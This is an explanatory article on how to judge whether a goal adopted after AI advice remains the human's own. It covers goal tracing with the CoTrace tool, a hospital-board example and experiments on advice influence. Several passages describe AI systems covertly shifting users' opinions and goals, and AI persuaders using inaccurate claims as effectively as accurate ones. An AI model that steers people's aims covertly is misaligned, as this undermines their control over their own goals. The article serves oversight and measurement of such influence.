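# AI Advice and Top-Level Human Goals: How to Judge Whose Goal It Is

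## What it means to set a top-level goal with AI advice

A top-level goal is an aim that someone pursues for its own sake within a given undertaking and uses to judge their plans and lesser goals. For example, a hospital may aim to shorten its waiting times, a government to make a poor region prosperous, or a student to become a doctor. People have always formed such aims with help from colleagues, consultants, teachers and books. They now also consult AI systems, especially the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A chatbot can propose an aim, refine its wording and supply arguments for it in a single conversation. When a person or organisation adopts such an aim, it is unclear whether a human set it.

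The finished product is a poor guide to who set its goals. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) describes two students who write essays with a language model. One types every word, but the model proposed the central thesis and restructured key paragraphs. The other dictates every goal and constraint over a hundred turns of dialogue and uses the model as a typist. An examiner who judged by who did the typing would be wrong about both students.

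### Goals, plans and undertakings

Psychologists commonly define a goal as a mental representation of a desired future state. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to office work and connects goals by two questions. Asking "why" about a goal identifies the broader goal it serves, and asking "how" identifies the steps that would achieve it. A plan answers the "how" question for a goal that someone has already set. A goal is top-level when the answer to "why" lies outside the undertaking.

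The same words can therefore describe a plan for one party and a goal for another. Suppose a maker of water pumps wants to double its sales abroad and decides to enter the Indian market. For the firm, this is a plan, because if Brazil offered the same sales sooner, the directors could drop India and lose nothing they cared about. The firm then appoints a team to open the Indian business. For the team, entering the Indian market is the goal, and they judge every hire, price and warehouse lease by it. If the firm switched to Brazil, it would still be pursuing its goal, but the team's undertaking would be over.

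*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) makes the same point with a delivery company. Hiring one driver is a low-level, operational matter for the company, but the job may be close to a strategic goal for the driver. A goal's level also changes with circumstances. Finding food, for example, is normally routine but becomes strategic in a crisis.

A top-level goal in this sense need not be what philosophers call a terminal goal, which is an end in itself. A hospital's top-level goal might be shorter waits, but it wants them for the sake of its patients' health, and ultimately for whatever makes health worth having. Chin and colleagues call these final reasons ideals and place them in a separate layer above an organisation's strategic goals.

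Anyone asking who set a top-level goal therefore has to specify the undertaking first. When an AI system recommended India to the pump maker, it was advising on a plan to meet the firm's goal of doubling foreign sales, and that goal did not change. But once the directors handed the recommendation down to the team, it became the team's top-level goal.

### The principal and the AI adviser

The principal is the person or body that has the right to set the goal and on whose behalf the AI system works, such as the student choosing a career, the directors of the pump maker or a city council. An AI adviser is an AI system that suggests, refines or justifies goals but has no right to adopt them. It differs from an AI system with a mandate to act because it lacks that right. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advice, similarly distinguishes choosing an adviser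 to consult from authorising it to act.

Designers of such systems tend to describe the adviser's role as modest. *Self++* (2026), a framework for AI assistance in virtual and augmented reality, has an adviser that lays out evidence and possible futures instead of a single best answer. The user can edit the goals and their weights, refuse a line of reasoning or ask for alternatives, and so stays the "author of the decision". Chin and colleagues go further for organisations setting high-level goals, suggesting that the AI system might only supply analysis and leave the goals to bodies such as management boards. By that standard, much of what people now ask of chatbots goes beyond an advisory role.

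### Suggesting, refining and justifying

An adviser can do three things to a goal, and each relates differently to goal origination. Goal origination is how someone comes to hold a goal, as distinct from how they carry it out.

An AI adviser can suggest a goal that the principal had not considered. Even a goal that seems to come from outside may reflect something the principal already cared about. Molinaro and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Bond, Carlson and Keeney, which found that people often left out objectives they later recognised as important, and that this also happened in organisations' strategic decisions. A principal who reads a suggestion and thinks "of course, I forgot that" has been reminded of an existing concern, but much more of the goal comes from the adviser if the principal thinks "I would never have wanted that, but it sounds good". The two reactions can look the same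 to an observer, and perhaps to the principal as well.

Suggestions also determine which options the principal compares. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), a set of design patterns for AI systems, gives the example of a community that has money to invest and explores what would follow from prioritizing energy output or land preservation. The pattern separates exploring a goal from adopting it. Participants may reject every alternative, and a revised goal takes effect only through the proper decision process. This helps protect the community from adopting a goal by accident, but gives less protection against overlooking alternatives. If nobody mentioned jobs, the participants may weigh energy against land carefully without ever considering jobs.

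Refining starts from an aim that the principal already holds in vague form. Molinaro and colleagues note that people often come to an AI system without a settled intention and work out what they want as they talk, so refinement is ordinary and often welcome. A definition from Chin and colleagues helps to show whether refinement changes the goal. They treat a goal as a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. A vague goal is then a large set, and refining it means picking a smaller set inside it. "Look after older patients better" contains both "fewer falls at home" and "shorter stays on the ward", so a principal who reaches either has got something they wanted. But the choice between the two commits money and staff for years, and the adviser may have made it. A new wording can also let in states that the old one ruled out, in which case the adviser has replaced the goal while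 appearing to refine it.

Kim and colleagues offer some evidence on this division of labour. They represent a goal as a desired outcome plus a list of requirements that someone can check one by one, and they separate the overall, or parent, goal from the child goals beneath it. In 638 logged conversations, the models rarely shaped the parent goal and contributed more as goals became more specific. This is somewhat reassuring, but the logs cover programming, data analysis, writing and planning, where a user usually already has a task. The finding may not apply to someone who asks a chatbot what to aim for.

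Justifying seems the most innocent of the three because the principal already favoured the goal, but how innocent it is depends on how firmly they favoured it. A good argument can turn a preference that would have faded into a commitment, and the argument is then part of how the principal came to hold the goal. In a group, reasons also win votes from people who had no preference. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier research in which AI-generated suggestions influenced the opinions people expressed, even though they kept final approval of the text. The reasons also matter after the goal is set, because they affect what the principal would later count as grounds for dropping it.

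### Why the origin of a goal counts as a sign of control

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. They shorten this to setting and getting goals. Most worries about AI and control are about getting goals, because the system might do something other than what its user wanted. But under their definition, a principal can also lose control by no longer setting the goals, even if every system works as its user wishes.

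Other writers make the same distinction. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) divides human agency into the power to define goals and the final authority over crucial choices, and requires both. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a study of conversations with humanlike chatbots, separates intention, which includes forming goals, from execution. Each may lie with the human, the AI system or both together.

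A navigation system shows why the line matters. A driver who enters an address gets there faster with it, and if a road closes and the system proposes a detour, the driver reaches the same place anyway. The tool extends the driver's control because the driver supplied the standard by which a route is good or bad. Now let the system choose the destination as well. The driver still arrives on time, every time, but a perfect record of arrivals is no longer evidence that the driver is in charge of where the car goes. (To infer control from such a record is circular, since the system helped to choose what counts as arriving.)

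Another reason to look at a goal's origin is that a wrong goal, unlike a wrong detour, may not become apparent within the hour, because there is nothing yet to check it against. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which sorts tasks by where human judgment has to enter, puts research agendas, policy goals and curriculum design in a class where the goal is "still being stipulated", so people can evaluate proposals but cannot verify a result. Chin and colleagues add that strategic goals are very hard to falsify when they are set and for a long time afterwards. They fear that organisations will take their stated objectives from AI-generated roadmaps, and that those objectives will drift from what the organisation values "without any single decision being clearly wrong". They argue for this mechanism but do not measure how often it occurs.

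The origin of a goal is some evidence of who is in control, but a person can adopt a goal from an AI or another person without losing control. Chin and colleagues themselves count it as a gain when AI systems bring up options that a person would have missed, and a student who becomes a doctor because a teacher suggested it is still in charge of her own life.

### The human who agreed, or the source of the proposal

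People asked who set an AI-recommended goal tend to give one of two quick answers, and each has a good deal behind it.

One answer is that the human who approves a goal has set it. Until the principal adopts a proposed goal, it is only advice, and if goals that came from outside didn't count, hardly anyone would have goals of their own. *The Ineliminable Anchor* takes roughly this view of goal-generating tasks. The AI system contributes analysis and advice, and human judgment enters at authorisation, where the principal keeps the authority to establish and revise the goal. Chin and colleagues similarly write that an individual's goals, however much society has shaped them, are "ratified within a single locus of agency", meaning that one mind finally accepts them. This answer also has the practical advantage of identifying someone who can be held responsible. Its weakness is that a principal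 who would have approved any proposal has formal authority but not real authority.

The other answer is that whoever proposed the goal has set it, and the person's agreement is a formality. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) give the best support for this answer in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. They object to models of AI safety that treat human intentions as having no outside causes, and they argue that AI systems could come to cause more and more of what people do while preserving "a false sense that humans are still the loci of causality". They also ran simulations in which a program recommended actions to a simulated human. When the program could affect the human's values, it changed the human's goals drastically, even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences. Simulations can show that such a shift is possible, but not how common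 it is among real people.

The argument of Mitelut and colleagues also creates a problem for this second answer. If human intentions have outside causes, so do an AI system's proposals, which come from its training on human writing and from the principal's request. The chain of causes is long and includes people at many points, with no obvious point at which the goal was set. Molinaro and colleagues suggest a more workable approach for software that stores people's goals. The software should record whether a goal came from the user or the system, and it should not automatically give a goal it inferred the same status as one the user has endorsed. Such a record has separate entries for a goal's origin and the user's acceptance of it, since neither can be inferred from the other.

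### An invented case: the hospital board

In this invented case, a nine-member hospital board has to choose the hospital's aim for the next five years. Before anyone consulted an AI system, the chair wrote a note that listed the aim as "cut waiting times", with 20% of new money going to community care, which people receive at home or in local clinics.

The board then consults an AI adviser, which proposes a different aim, "keep people out of hospital", with 50% of new money for community care. The adviser refines the wording over twelve turns of conversation and writes the case for the new aim. The board adopts the new aim by 7 votes to 2, with 44% of new money for community care.

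The board is the principal, and the undertaking is running the hospital over five years. The adviser performed all three acts, though the aim it justified was one it had suggested itself. Keeping people out of hospital could have been a plan for cutting waiting times, since fewer patients make shorter queues, but the board adopted it as the aim, replacing the chair's goal. Suppose that admissions fall over the five years while the patients who still need surgery wait longer. The board would then have achieved its new aim but not the chair's.

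Someone who believes that the yes settles the matter will point to the seven votes, and someone who looks to the source will point to the adviser's proposal. Neither has an easy time with the 44%, a figure that appears in neither the chair's note nor the proposal. To judge whether the aim is still the board's own, one has to ask, in this order:

1. Who proposed the goal, including its wording and the share of money attached to it?
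2. Did the advice change the goal, compared with what the board would have chosen without it or with different advice?
3. Who could have decided otherwise, in practice as well as by right?
4. Do the members endorse the aim on reflection, and are the reasons they give their own or the adviser's?
5. How far do the answers to these questions rest on values that the adviser helped to form?

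## Tracing who proposed the goal

To find out who proposed a goal, someone has to review the record of how it came about. For one person, this is usually a chat log. An organisation will also have drafts, emails and minutes written between the chat and the decision. Reading the whole record from the start and forming an impression works badly. When Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to judge how far other students had relied on a chatbot, both found the raw logs slow to read, and one said that a reader may read only the beginning.

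Tracing works better when it starts from the goal exactly as the principal adopted it. The evaluator writes that goal down and splits it into requirements, which are conditions that anyone can check with a yes or a no. For each requirement, the evaluator finds the turn (one party's message) where it first appeared, notes who wrote it, and then looks through the earlier turns for what led to it. A direct proposal states the requirement or changes it. An indirect prompt supplies something else, such as a draft or a question, from which the other party forms the requirement.

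Splitting a goal into parts matters because the parts can come from different sources. A student who decides to become a doctor in a rural clinic may have wanted to be a doctor before talking to the AI and got the idea of working in a rural clinic from the conversation.

### How CoTrace works

CoTrace, the tool that Kim and colleagues built to analyse their 638 conversations, automates this procedure by using language models to read them. It represents a goal as a pair, g = (o, R), where o is the desired outcome and R = {r₁, …, rₖ} is the set of requirements the outcome must meet. If o is a one-day itinerary for Manhattan, one member of R might be a rest stop after lunch. The whole itinerary is the parent goal, the afternoon plan is a child goal, and both break down into individual requirements.

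The tool works in four stages:

1. It breaks each message into actions, the smallest things a speaker does in a turn, such as asking, constraining or supplying code. It links each action to an outcome and gives it a role. A shaper action proposes or changes goals, ideas or requirements, an executor action carries them out, and anything else counts as "other".
2. It extracts the requirements for each outcome, links them to the actions that created them, and keeps a history of how the speakers created, revised and deleted them.
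3. It looks for earlier actions that led to each requirement. A filter first drops turns whose wording has too little in common with the turn where the requirement appeared. A language model then labels each remaining action as having a direct connection, an implicit connection or no connection to the requirement.
4. It turns the labels into scores. An action in the turn where the requirement originated gets 5, any other direct connection gets 4 or 5, an implicit connection gets 1 to 3, and an unconnected action gets 0.

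The contribution of speaker p, acting in role ρ, to requirement r is then

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ 1[role(a) = ρ] × I(a → r),

where the sum runs over all of p's actions a. The term 1[role(a) = ρ] equals 1 if the action has the role in question and 0 if it does not, and I(a → r) is the score from the fourth stage. Suppose a user asks for a relaxed pace and the model responds by adding the rest stop. If the judge gives the user's request an implicit score of 2, the shaping scores for that requirement are 2 for the user and 5 for the model. Adding up such scores over all the requirements gives each party's share of the whole goal.

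Kim and colleagues call I(a → r) an influence score, but it measures a connection that a judge sees in the text, not the difference the advice made. Measuring that difference requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the advice.

### Eleven kinds of indirect prompt

Either party can prompt the other. One researcher read samples of indirect influence from the logs and sorted them into 11 patterns in four groups.

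| Group | What one party does, and what the other then specifies |
|---|---|
| Underspecified intent or preference | States a broad goal → a concrete requirement; hints at preferences → an explicit requirement |
| Artifact-triggered elaboration | Delivers a draft → a refinement; gives background → a requirement built around it; lays out a plan → a further step |
| Problem-triggered revision | Reports a fault → a correction; reveals a complication → a simplification |
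| Interactional steering | Offers options → a choice among them; asks for a recommendation → a strategy; invites more → next steps; asks for something that runs → set-up instructions |

The researchers classified 60 requirements by hand, 30 created by users and 30 by models, to see how common the groups are. Of the users' requirements, 60% followed an artifact, typically a draft in which the user noticed something missing. Models mostly created requirements after users had left their intent vague (46.7%) or had steered the conversation with an open request (36.7%). These proportions are rough because the samples are small.

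Offering options deserves the most suspicion in a conversation about aims. If an AI adviser lists three possible aims and the principal picks one, CoTrace treats the principal as the creator of the requirement and the adviser as an indirect influence. The principal's choice scores 5 and the adviser's list at most 3, even though the adviser proposed every aim on the list. Anyone tracing a goal by hand should therefore record who wrote the list as well as who chose from it.

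### What the logs and simulations show

In the 638 conversations, humans supplied 75–89% of the goal shaping, depending on the kind of task, and models supplied 11–26%. Models did 96–99% of the execution. They contributed more to goal shaping in technical work. In data analysis, they overtook users in creating requirements as the conversations went on. They also tended to add technical constraints and correctness checks that users rarely specified.

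Models rarely shaped parent goals in CoTrace, but a parent goal there is usually something the conversation is meant to produce. The instructions for extracting outcomes allow a decision or a piece of advice to count. Someone who types "What should I do with my life?" has therefore already set the parent goal, a decision about a career, and if the model answers "medicine", that is recorded below it as a requirement. The finding shows that people generally decide what they want from the conversation, though the aim they go on to pursue may still come from it.

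Models also create a larger share of requirements in ordinary chat than when they work as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools and need not explain each step. In data analysis, models created 47.03% of requirements in chat and 5.56% as agents. The shares were 33.11% and 5.33% in academic writing, and 37.74% and 18.35% in planning. The chat and agent logs came from different collections, so the users and models differed too.

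To isolate the effect of the setting, Kim and colleagues ran 288 simulated collaborations in which language models played both the user and the assistant. The two settings differed only in whether the assistant had to send a message before using a tool. Assistants that had to do so contributed directly to 42.9% of requirements, compared with 24.5% for agents, which could use tools without sending a message first. Having to write a message gave the assistants a chance to propose what should come next, whereas the agents mostly wrote afterwards to report what they had done. CoTrace counts only requirements that someone states, so it can miss choices that agents make silently, and their lower figure doesn't mean that they leave more decisions to the user.

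The simulation most relevant to top-level goals varied the user's behavior. With an ordinary simulated user, the assistant generated 30.65% of the requirements. Its share rose to 69.64% when the user gave only tentative hints, and to 51.47% when the user steered with open questions and delegation. Some increase was almost inevitable, because the researchers had told the vague user not to volunteer detailed requirements. But a person who asks a chatbot what to aim for is vague in the same way. For that person, the 11–26% from the logs is probably too low, although a simulation with three kinds of office and travel task is too narrow to estimate the true share from.

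The work was not clearly better when the assistant did more to shape it. The number of requirements created in a session had almost no correlation with the quality of the result (−0.002). Assistants' requirements were satisfied more often than users' (75.1% against 62.7%), largely because the assistant often introduced a requirement and fulfilled it in the same turn. Without those cases, the assistants' rate fell to 61.5%.

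### What people notice when they see the trace

Kim and colleagues also showed ten people a CoTrace analysis of their own conversations, in which each had used a chatbot to plan a day's sightseeing for visiting parents. The participants rated their own and the chatbot's contributions on a 5-point scale before and after seeing the analysis. Nine of the ten said it helped them notice something new, and several were surprised by how much the chatbot had decided without being asked.

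The paper's headline result, a shift of nearly 2 points in perceived contributions, refers to a 1.8-point drop in how much of the execution participants credited to themselves. Their ratings of goal shaping also moved, by 1.0 point for themselves and 1.6 for the chatbot, but some rose and others fell. On average, participants gave themselves slightly more credit for the goals (+0.2) and the chatbot slightly less (−0.4). These results don't support the idea that people generally overrate their part in setting goals. If one trusts the tool's numbers more than the participants' first impressions, the results do suggest that an individual can be well off in either direction. Some of the movement may be anchoring, since participants had just seen the tool's scores.

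When the same people planned another trip with a human partner, indirect influence made up 14.8% of influential utterances, compared with 25.3% with the chatbot. This is a reason to look for indirect prompts in a chat log as well as open proposals.

### Scoring the hospital board's aim

Suppose the hospital's record consists of the twelve-turn chat and the minutes of the board meeting. The chair opens the chat by asking what the hospital should aim for over the next five years, and does not paste in the earlier note. In turn 2, the adviser proposes its own aim and the 50% share for community care. The later turns add no requirement, and the board settles on 44% at its meeting.

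In CoTrace's terms, o is a decision about the hospital's aim, and R has four members. The table gives the shaping scores under the paper's rule, with one action per turn for simplicity. The scores of 2 and 3 are judgments about implicit connections.

| Requirement | First appears | Humans | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aim covers five years | Turn 1, chair | 5 | 0 |
| The aim is to keep people out of hospital | Turn 2, adviser | 2 | 5 |
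| Part of the new money goes to community care | Turn 2, adviser | 0 | 5 |
| That part is 44% | Board meeting | 5 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **12** | **13** |

The chair gets 2 points for the broad question that prompted the new aim, and the adviser gets 3 for the 50% figure that prompted the 44% figure. The adviser ends with 13 of the 25 points, or 52%.

That total is much less informative than the rows. It gives the five-year period the same weight as the aim itself, though the board will judge everything else by the aim. It also gives the board full credit for the 44%, however close that figure is to the adviser's 50%. The adviser gets no points for writing the case for the aim, because drafting a text on request counts as execution, even if the text persuaded several members.

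The score in the second row also depends on when the aim became a requirement. CoTrace's instructions exclude suggestions until someone adopts them as binding. A strict judge could therefore date the aim from the vote and give the board 5 points for it, with the adviser's proposal as a direct connection worth 4 or 5. The score would then depend on whether proposing or approving a goal counts as setting it, which is the question people consulted the record to answer. The dates and names in the table are the same either way, so they are the part worth keeping.

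### How tracing goes wrong

An AI judge can credit the wrong party. One of the researchers checked samples of CoTrace's output and accepted 96.6% of the goals, 92.2% of the requirements and 95.1% of the influence labels. In six of the nine faulty labels, the judge had credited the wrong party. In some of these, it gave the user the main credit for a concrete requirement that the model had derived from the user's broad goal. This is the worst kind of mistake when judging whose goal it is, because it makes the adviser's contribution look like the principal's.

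Kim and colleagues tested how much such errors matter by corrupting up to 30% of the labels at random, and their main findings held up in most or all of the trials. But random errors partly cancel out, unlike errors that favour one party. The results also depend on the judge. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, traced 77% of requirements to the assistant, while the study's main judge, GPT-5.2, traced 37%. Larger models agreed with GPT-5.2 much more closely. A single top-level goal has few requirements, so two people can trace them by hand and compare their answers, which is safer than relying on any one model.

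The 638 logs are also an unusual selection. They come from *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 142,808 conversations that users had chosen to share by public link. People are less likely to share a chat in which they decided to leave a job, or in which a company settled its strategy. Kim and colleagues kept fewer than one in 200 of these conversations. They required English, at least eight messages and one of four kinds of task, and they discarded conversations that seemed random or tangential. One of their topic labels covered relationships and personal reflection, but it was not among the four. Conversations in which people work out what they want may also wander enough to seem tangential.

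A more serious limitation for individual cases is that CoTrace takes one conversation as its input, so it misses anything that happened earlier. A student who opens a chat with "I want to be a doctor" will appear to be the source of that goal, even if another chatbot suggested it a month before. An adviser can also appear to be the source of a goal that the principal has held for years but not mentioned.

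Even with a complete record, whoever mentions a goal first did not necessarily cause the principal to hold it. The adviser may have suggested in turn 2 a goal that the chair was about to type in turn 3. An adviser can also move a principal towards a goal without naming it, for instance by asking what a hospital is for. CoTrace's similarity filter may discard that question because it shares so little wording with the goal that follows. A trace also misses most of the thinking outside the chat. One participant in the sightseeing study objected that the tool gave him no credit for choosing among the chatbot's suggestions.

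Reviewers can disagree about what even a good trace means. The two graduate students who reviewed other students' logs both had CoTrace's analysis, but one gave a student 0 for the assignment because the chatbot had done it, and the other left the same student's mark at 100.

### A written statement of aims before consulting the AI

When a record starts too late, the simplest remedy is for the principal to write down what they want before opening the chat, in order of importance, with the date and any figures they have in mind. They should also note what they haven't decided. A later reader can then tell whether the adviser filled in something undecided or replaced a goal the principal already had.

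Memory is a poor substitute for such a statement. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of short solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then to write a sentence about each. A chatbot supplied half of the ideas and half of the sentences. A week later, participants saw the sentences again and said whether they had come up with the underlying idea alone or with AI support. When they had done both steps alone, their estimated chance of answering correctly was 92.4%. When the idea came from the chatbot and they had written the sentence themselves, it was 37.7%, so they usually claimed the chatbot's idea as their own. They also overestimated how well they had done.

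These participants produced 40 ideas of a few words each in one sitting. A board will remember its five-year aim better than they remembered those ideas, but it may still forget who first suggested the aim. People who take an aim from an adviser and write it up in their own words are in the same position as the participants who did worst.

In the hospital case, the statement is the chair's note, with its 20% for community care. Adding it to the record moves the origin of spending on community care from the adviser to the chair, so that row changes from 0–5 to 5–0. If the board had the note's 20% in mind when it settled on 44%, the humans might get another 2 points. The adviser's share of the total then falls from 52% to 30%. The note also shows that the chair already had an aim, which the adviser's proposal displaced. From the chat and minutes alone, the adviser would seem to have answered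 an open question.

A statement like this may leave out an aim that the principal forgot to list, or repeat what an AI system suggested earlier. It also records only one person's view, so a group needs one from each member, written separately. At the hospital, only the chair wrote one, and some of the other eight members may have wanted to keep people out of hospital all along.

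## Testing whether the advice changed the goal

The chair's note shows that the board's aim replaced an earlier one, but not that the AI's advice caused the change. Boards change their minds between a first note and a vote for many reasons, and this one might have dropped the chair's aim after an hour's discussion without an AI adviser.

Nobody can observe what the board would have chosen without the advice, or with different advice. Researchers deal with this by comparing groups of similar people, but someone judging a single decision has to use rougher substitutes.

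### Adoption and influence

Suppose 100 people ask an AI adviser what to aim for, and 75 adopt the aim it recommends. Another 100 similar people choose without advice, and 55 pick the same aim. The adoption rate is 75%, but the advice accounts for only 20 percentage points of it. In Luettgau and colleagues (2025), 75% of people said they had followed a chatbot's personal advice. That figure is also an adoption rate, so it doesn't show how many would have done the same thing without the advice.

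The 20 points are a net figure. If the advice deterred nobody, it persuaded exactly 20 people, and any one of the 75 adopters has a 27% chance of being among them. But the advice might instead have persuaded 45 people and deterred 25 who would otherwise have chosen the aim. The totals would be the same, but each adopter's chance of having been persuaded would be 60%. Even a perfect experiment can't determine where between 27% and 60% that chance lies.

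Advice can also influence people who reject it. The hospital board rejected the adviser's figure of 50% for community care, but it may have greatly influenced the 44% the board chose.

### The weight of advice

Where a goal includes a number, psychologists who study advice-taking measure how far a person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

A weight of 0 means that the person kept their initial figure, 1 means that they took the advice exactly, and a negative weight means that they moved away from it. If we take the chair's 20% as the hospital board's initial figure, the weight is (44 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 0.8, so the board moved four-fifths of the way to the adviser's figure.

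That result depends heavily on the 20%, which was one person's view. If the nine members had each written down a figure beforehand and the average had been 40%, the weight would be (44 − 40) / (50 − 40) = 0.4. The formula also measures movement whatever its cause, so the weight would still be 0.8 if the finance director had persuaded the board to go from 20% to 44%.

A bigger problem arises when the aim itself changes in kind, because no scale runs from "cut waiting times" to "keep people out of hospital". The share of money can't substitute for that scale. The board could have kept the chair's aim and still put 44% into community care as a plan for achieving it, which would give a weight of 0.8 with the top-level goal unchanged. It could also have adopted the new aim and left the share at 20%, which would give a weight of 0 even though the standard for judging every plan had changed. It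 is better to use the formula only for the share of money and to ask separately whether the board would have adopted the aim without the advice.

### Three ways to measure influence

Experimenters use three designs, often in combination.

| Design | What researchers compare | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-advice control | People who received advice and similar people who received none | How far the advice moved the average choice | Whether it moved individuals in opposite directions that cancel out |
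| Opposite advice, assigned at random | People advised one way and people advised the other way | Whether the content of the advice changes the choice | What people would have chosen with no advice |
| Initial choice recorded first | Each person's choice before and after | Who moved, and how far | Whether they would have moved anyway on second thoughts |

Random assignment matters because people who seek out an AI adviser may already differ from those who don't. Recording the initial choice also has a drawback, since committing to it in writing may make people more reluctant to change it.

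### Opposite advice on moral questions

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an experiment with 1,851 Americans. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. Each participant then read one of these answers and judged a case of that kind. In the "bridge" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger onto the track. The advice flipped the majority's judgment, whether the researchers credited it to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser. They analysed only the 767 people who could afterwards identify the adviser and the advice, so the result describes people who had paid attention.

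Of these people, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments they said they would have made differed between the two groups in line with the advice, much as their real judgments did. If they had been right, the two groups would have given similar answers. Asking a principal "would you have chosen this anyway?" is therefore a poor test of whether advice influenced them.

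In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) repeated their bridge experiment with 1,269 people, removing the arguments from half of the advice. When ChatGPT argued for the push, 70% of people judged it right, compared with 27% when it argued against, close to the 63% and 25% of the first experiment. When ChatGPT gave a recommendation without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. The researchers suspect that people facing a dilemma will take almost any advice that gets them out of it. The quality of reasons may still matter. In *Tailored to you*, a study of personalised chatbots, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted badly justified moral advice. Both findings could hold if a bad reason puts people off advice more than a good one persuades them to take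 it.

Advice influences some decisions less than others. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found, in two studies with 1,925 people, that ChatGPT's advice had an effect similar to an expert's on moral judgments and other decisions. But it had less influence on decisions rooted in negative emotions, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect.

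A trolley problem is also very different from a career or a five-year plan, because the reader has nothing at stake and perhaps no settled view. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to goals by measuring the values behind such judgments. In the study, 124 people responded to 20 moral dilemmas alone and, a week later, discussed them with one of two chatbots. One chatbot argued from fixed moral rules and the other from the greatest overall well-being. Each strengthened people's inclination towards its own principles and did not change their inclination towards the other's. Straight after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in attachment to rules and by 0.98 in attachment to overall well-being. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Participants answered the same dilemmas each time,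 so some of this persistence may come from remembering their earlier answers.

Advice can change people's opinions even when they didn't ask for it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant set up to favour one side, and both their writing and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards shifted towards that side. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same shift in two further experiments with 2,582 people, on issues that included the death penalty and votes for felons. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, the participants did not notice the shift, and explaining the assistant's bias to them,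 before or after, did not reduce it.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation for this. People who write with such an assistant stop drawing ideas from memory and instead evaluate and elaborate the ideas it suggests. A board that edits an adviser's draft case for an aim may be doing the same.

### The pension experiment

When a goal has several parts, it is easy to misread how a person moves towards advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employed South Koreans to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. They then randomly showed each participant either an aggressive AI-generated portfolio, with 30% in a single very risky product, or a conservative one, with 5% in that product. Participants could then revise their own portfolios, and could earn a bonus that depended on how their final portfolio did in a simulation.

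To measure influence, the researchers placed every portfolio p on a line between the conservative recommendation (C) and the aggressive one (A):

a(p) = (A − C) · (p − C) / ‖A − C‖²

On this line, the conservative recommendation is at 0 and the aggressive one is at 1. After adjustment for starting positions, people who saw the aggressive recommendation finished 0.37 further along the line than people who saw the conservative one (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43). The gap between the two groups' final portfolios was therefore about 37% of the gap between the recommendations. People were randomly assigned a recommendation, so the advice must have caused this difference. A short explanation of the portfolio made no reliable difference, as with the moral advice.

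81% of participants revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation they had seen. The weight of advice, a measure extended here to cover eleven products, averaged 0.51 among those who revised and 0.41 among all participants.

The average distance between people's portfolios and the recommendation they saw fell from 0.52 to 0.41. That drop alone doesn't show how far they followed the advice, because they also moved 0.03 closer to the recommendation they had not seen. From where most people started, the two recommendations lay in roughly the same direction, so a step towards one was partly a step towards the other. (The average cosine of the angle between the two directions was 0.70, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.) When Choi and colleagues included both gaps in one analysis, people's changes were related to the recommendation they had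 seen, with a coefficient of 0.369, but hardly at all to the other, at 0.001. This comparison showed that the participants were responding to the advice they had received.

The hospital has no such comparison. The board started at 20%, so any proposal to spend more on community care would be in the direction it moved. Suppose another AI system had proposed 60% and the board never saw the proposal. The board's move to 44% would still give that advice a weight of (44 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.6. The 0.8 therefore shows that the board moved toward its adviser's proposal, but not that it moved because of the adviser. Even the pension experiment had no group that revised without advice, so we can't tell from it how much people would have changed on a second look.

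### Trying to persuade and merely advising

AI systems instructed to persuade have the largest effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political, to rule out the effect of simply having a conversation. The AI persuaders moved opinions about 13 points further than the control chat did, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. Their advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and inaccurate claims worked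 about as well as accurate ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control chat, and a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

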